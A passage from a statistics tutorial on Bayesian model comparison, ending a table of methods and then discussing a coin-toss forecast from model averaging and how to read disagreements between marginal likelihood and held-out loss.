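| Comparing models with vague or improper priors | Held-out loss or conditional marginal likelihood | The false-alarm rate, if the claim is scientific |
| Forecasting when several models remain plausible | No choice needed: average them by posterior probability | Whether the prior widths alone decide the weights |

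For the ten tosses, the last row gives a forecast of 0.573 for heads, between the fair coin's 0.5 and the unknown-bias model's 0.667.

When the marginal likelihood and the held-out loss favor different models, it helps to plot the average loss of each successive forecast before choosing between them. Fong and Holmes suggest reporting the early and late parts of the total loss separately and treating the early part as a score for the prior. If a model falls behind only in its first few forecasts and predicts better than its rival afterwards, as the nine-frequency model did, the easiest improvement is probably a better prior.
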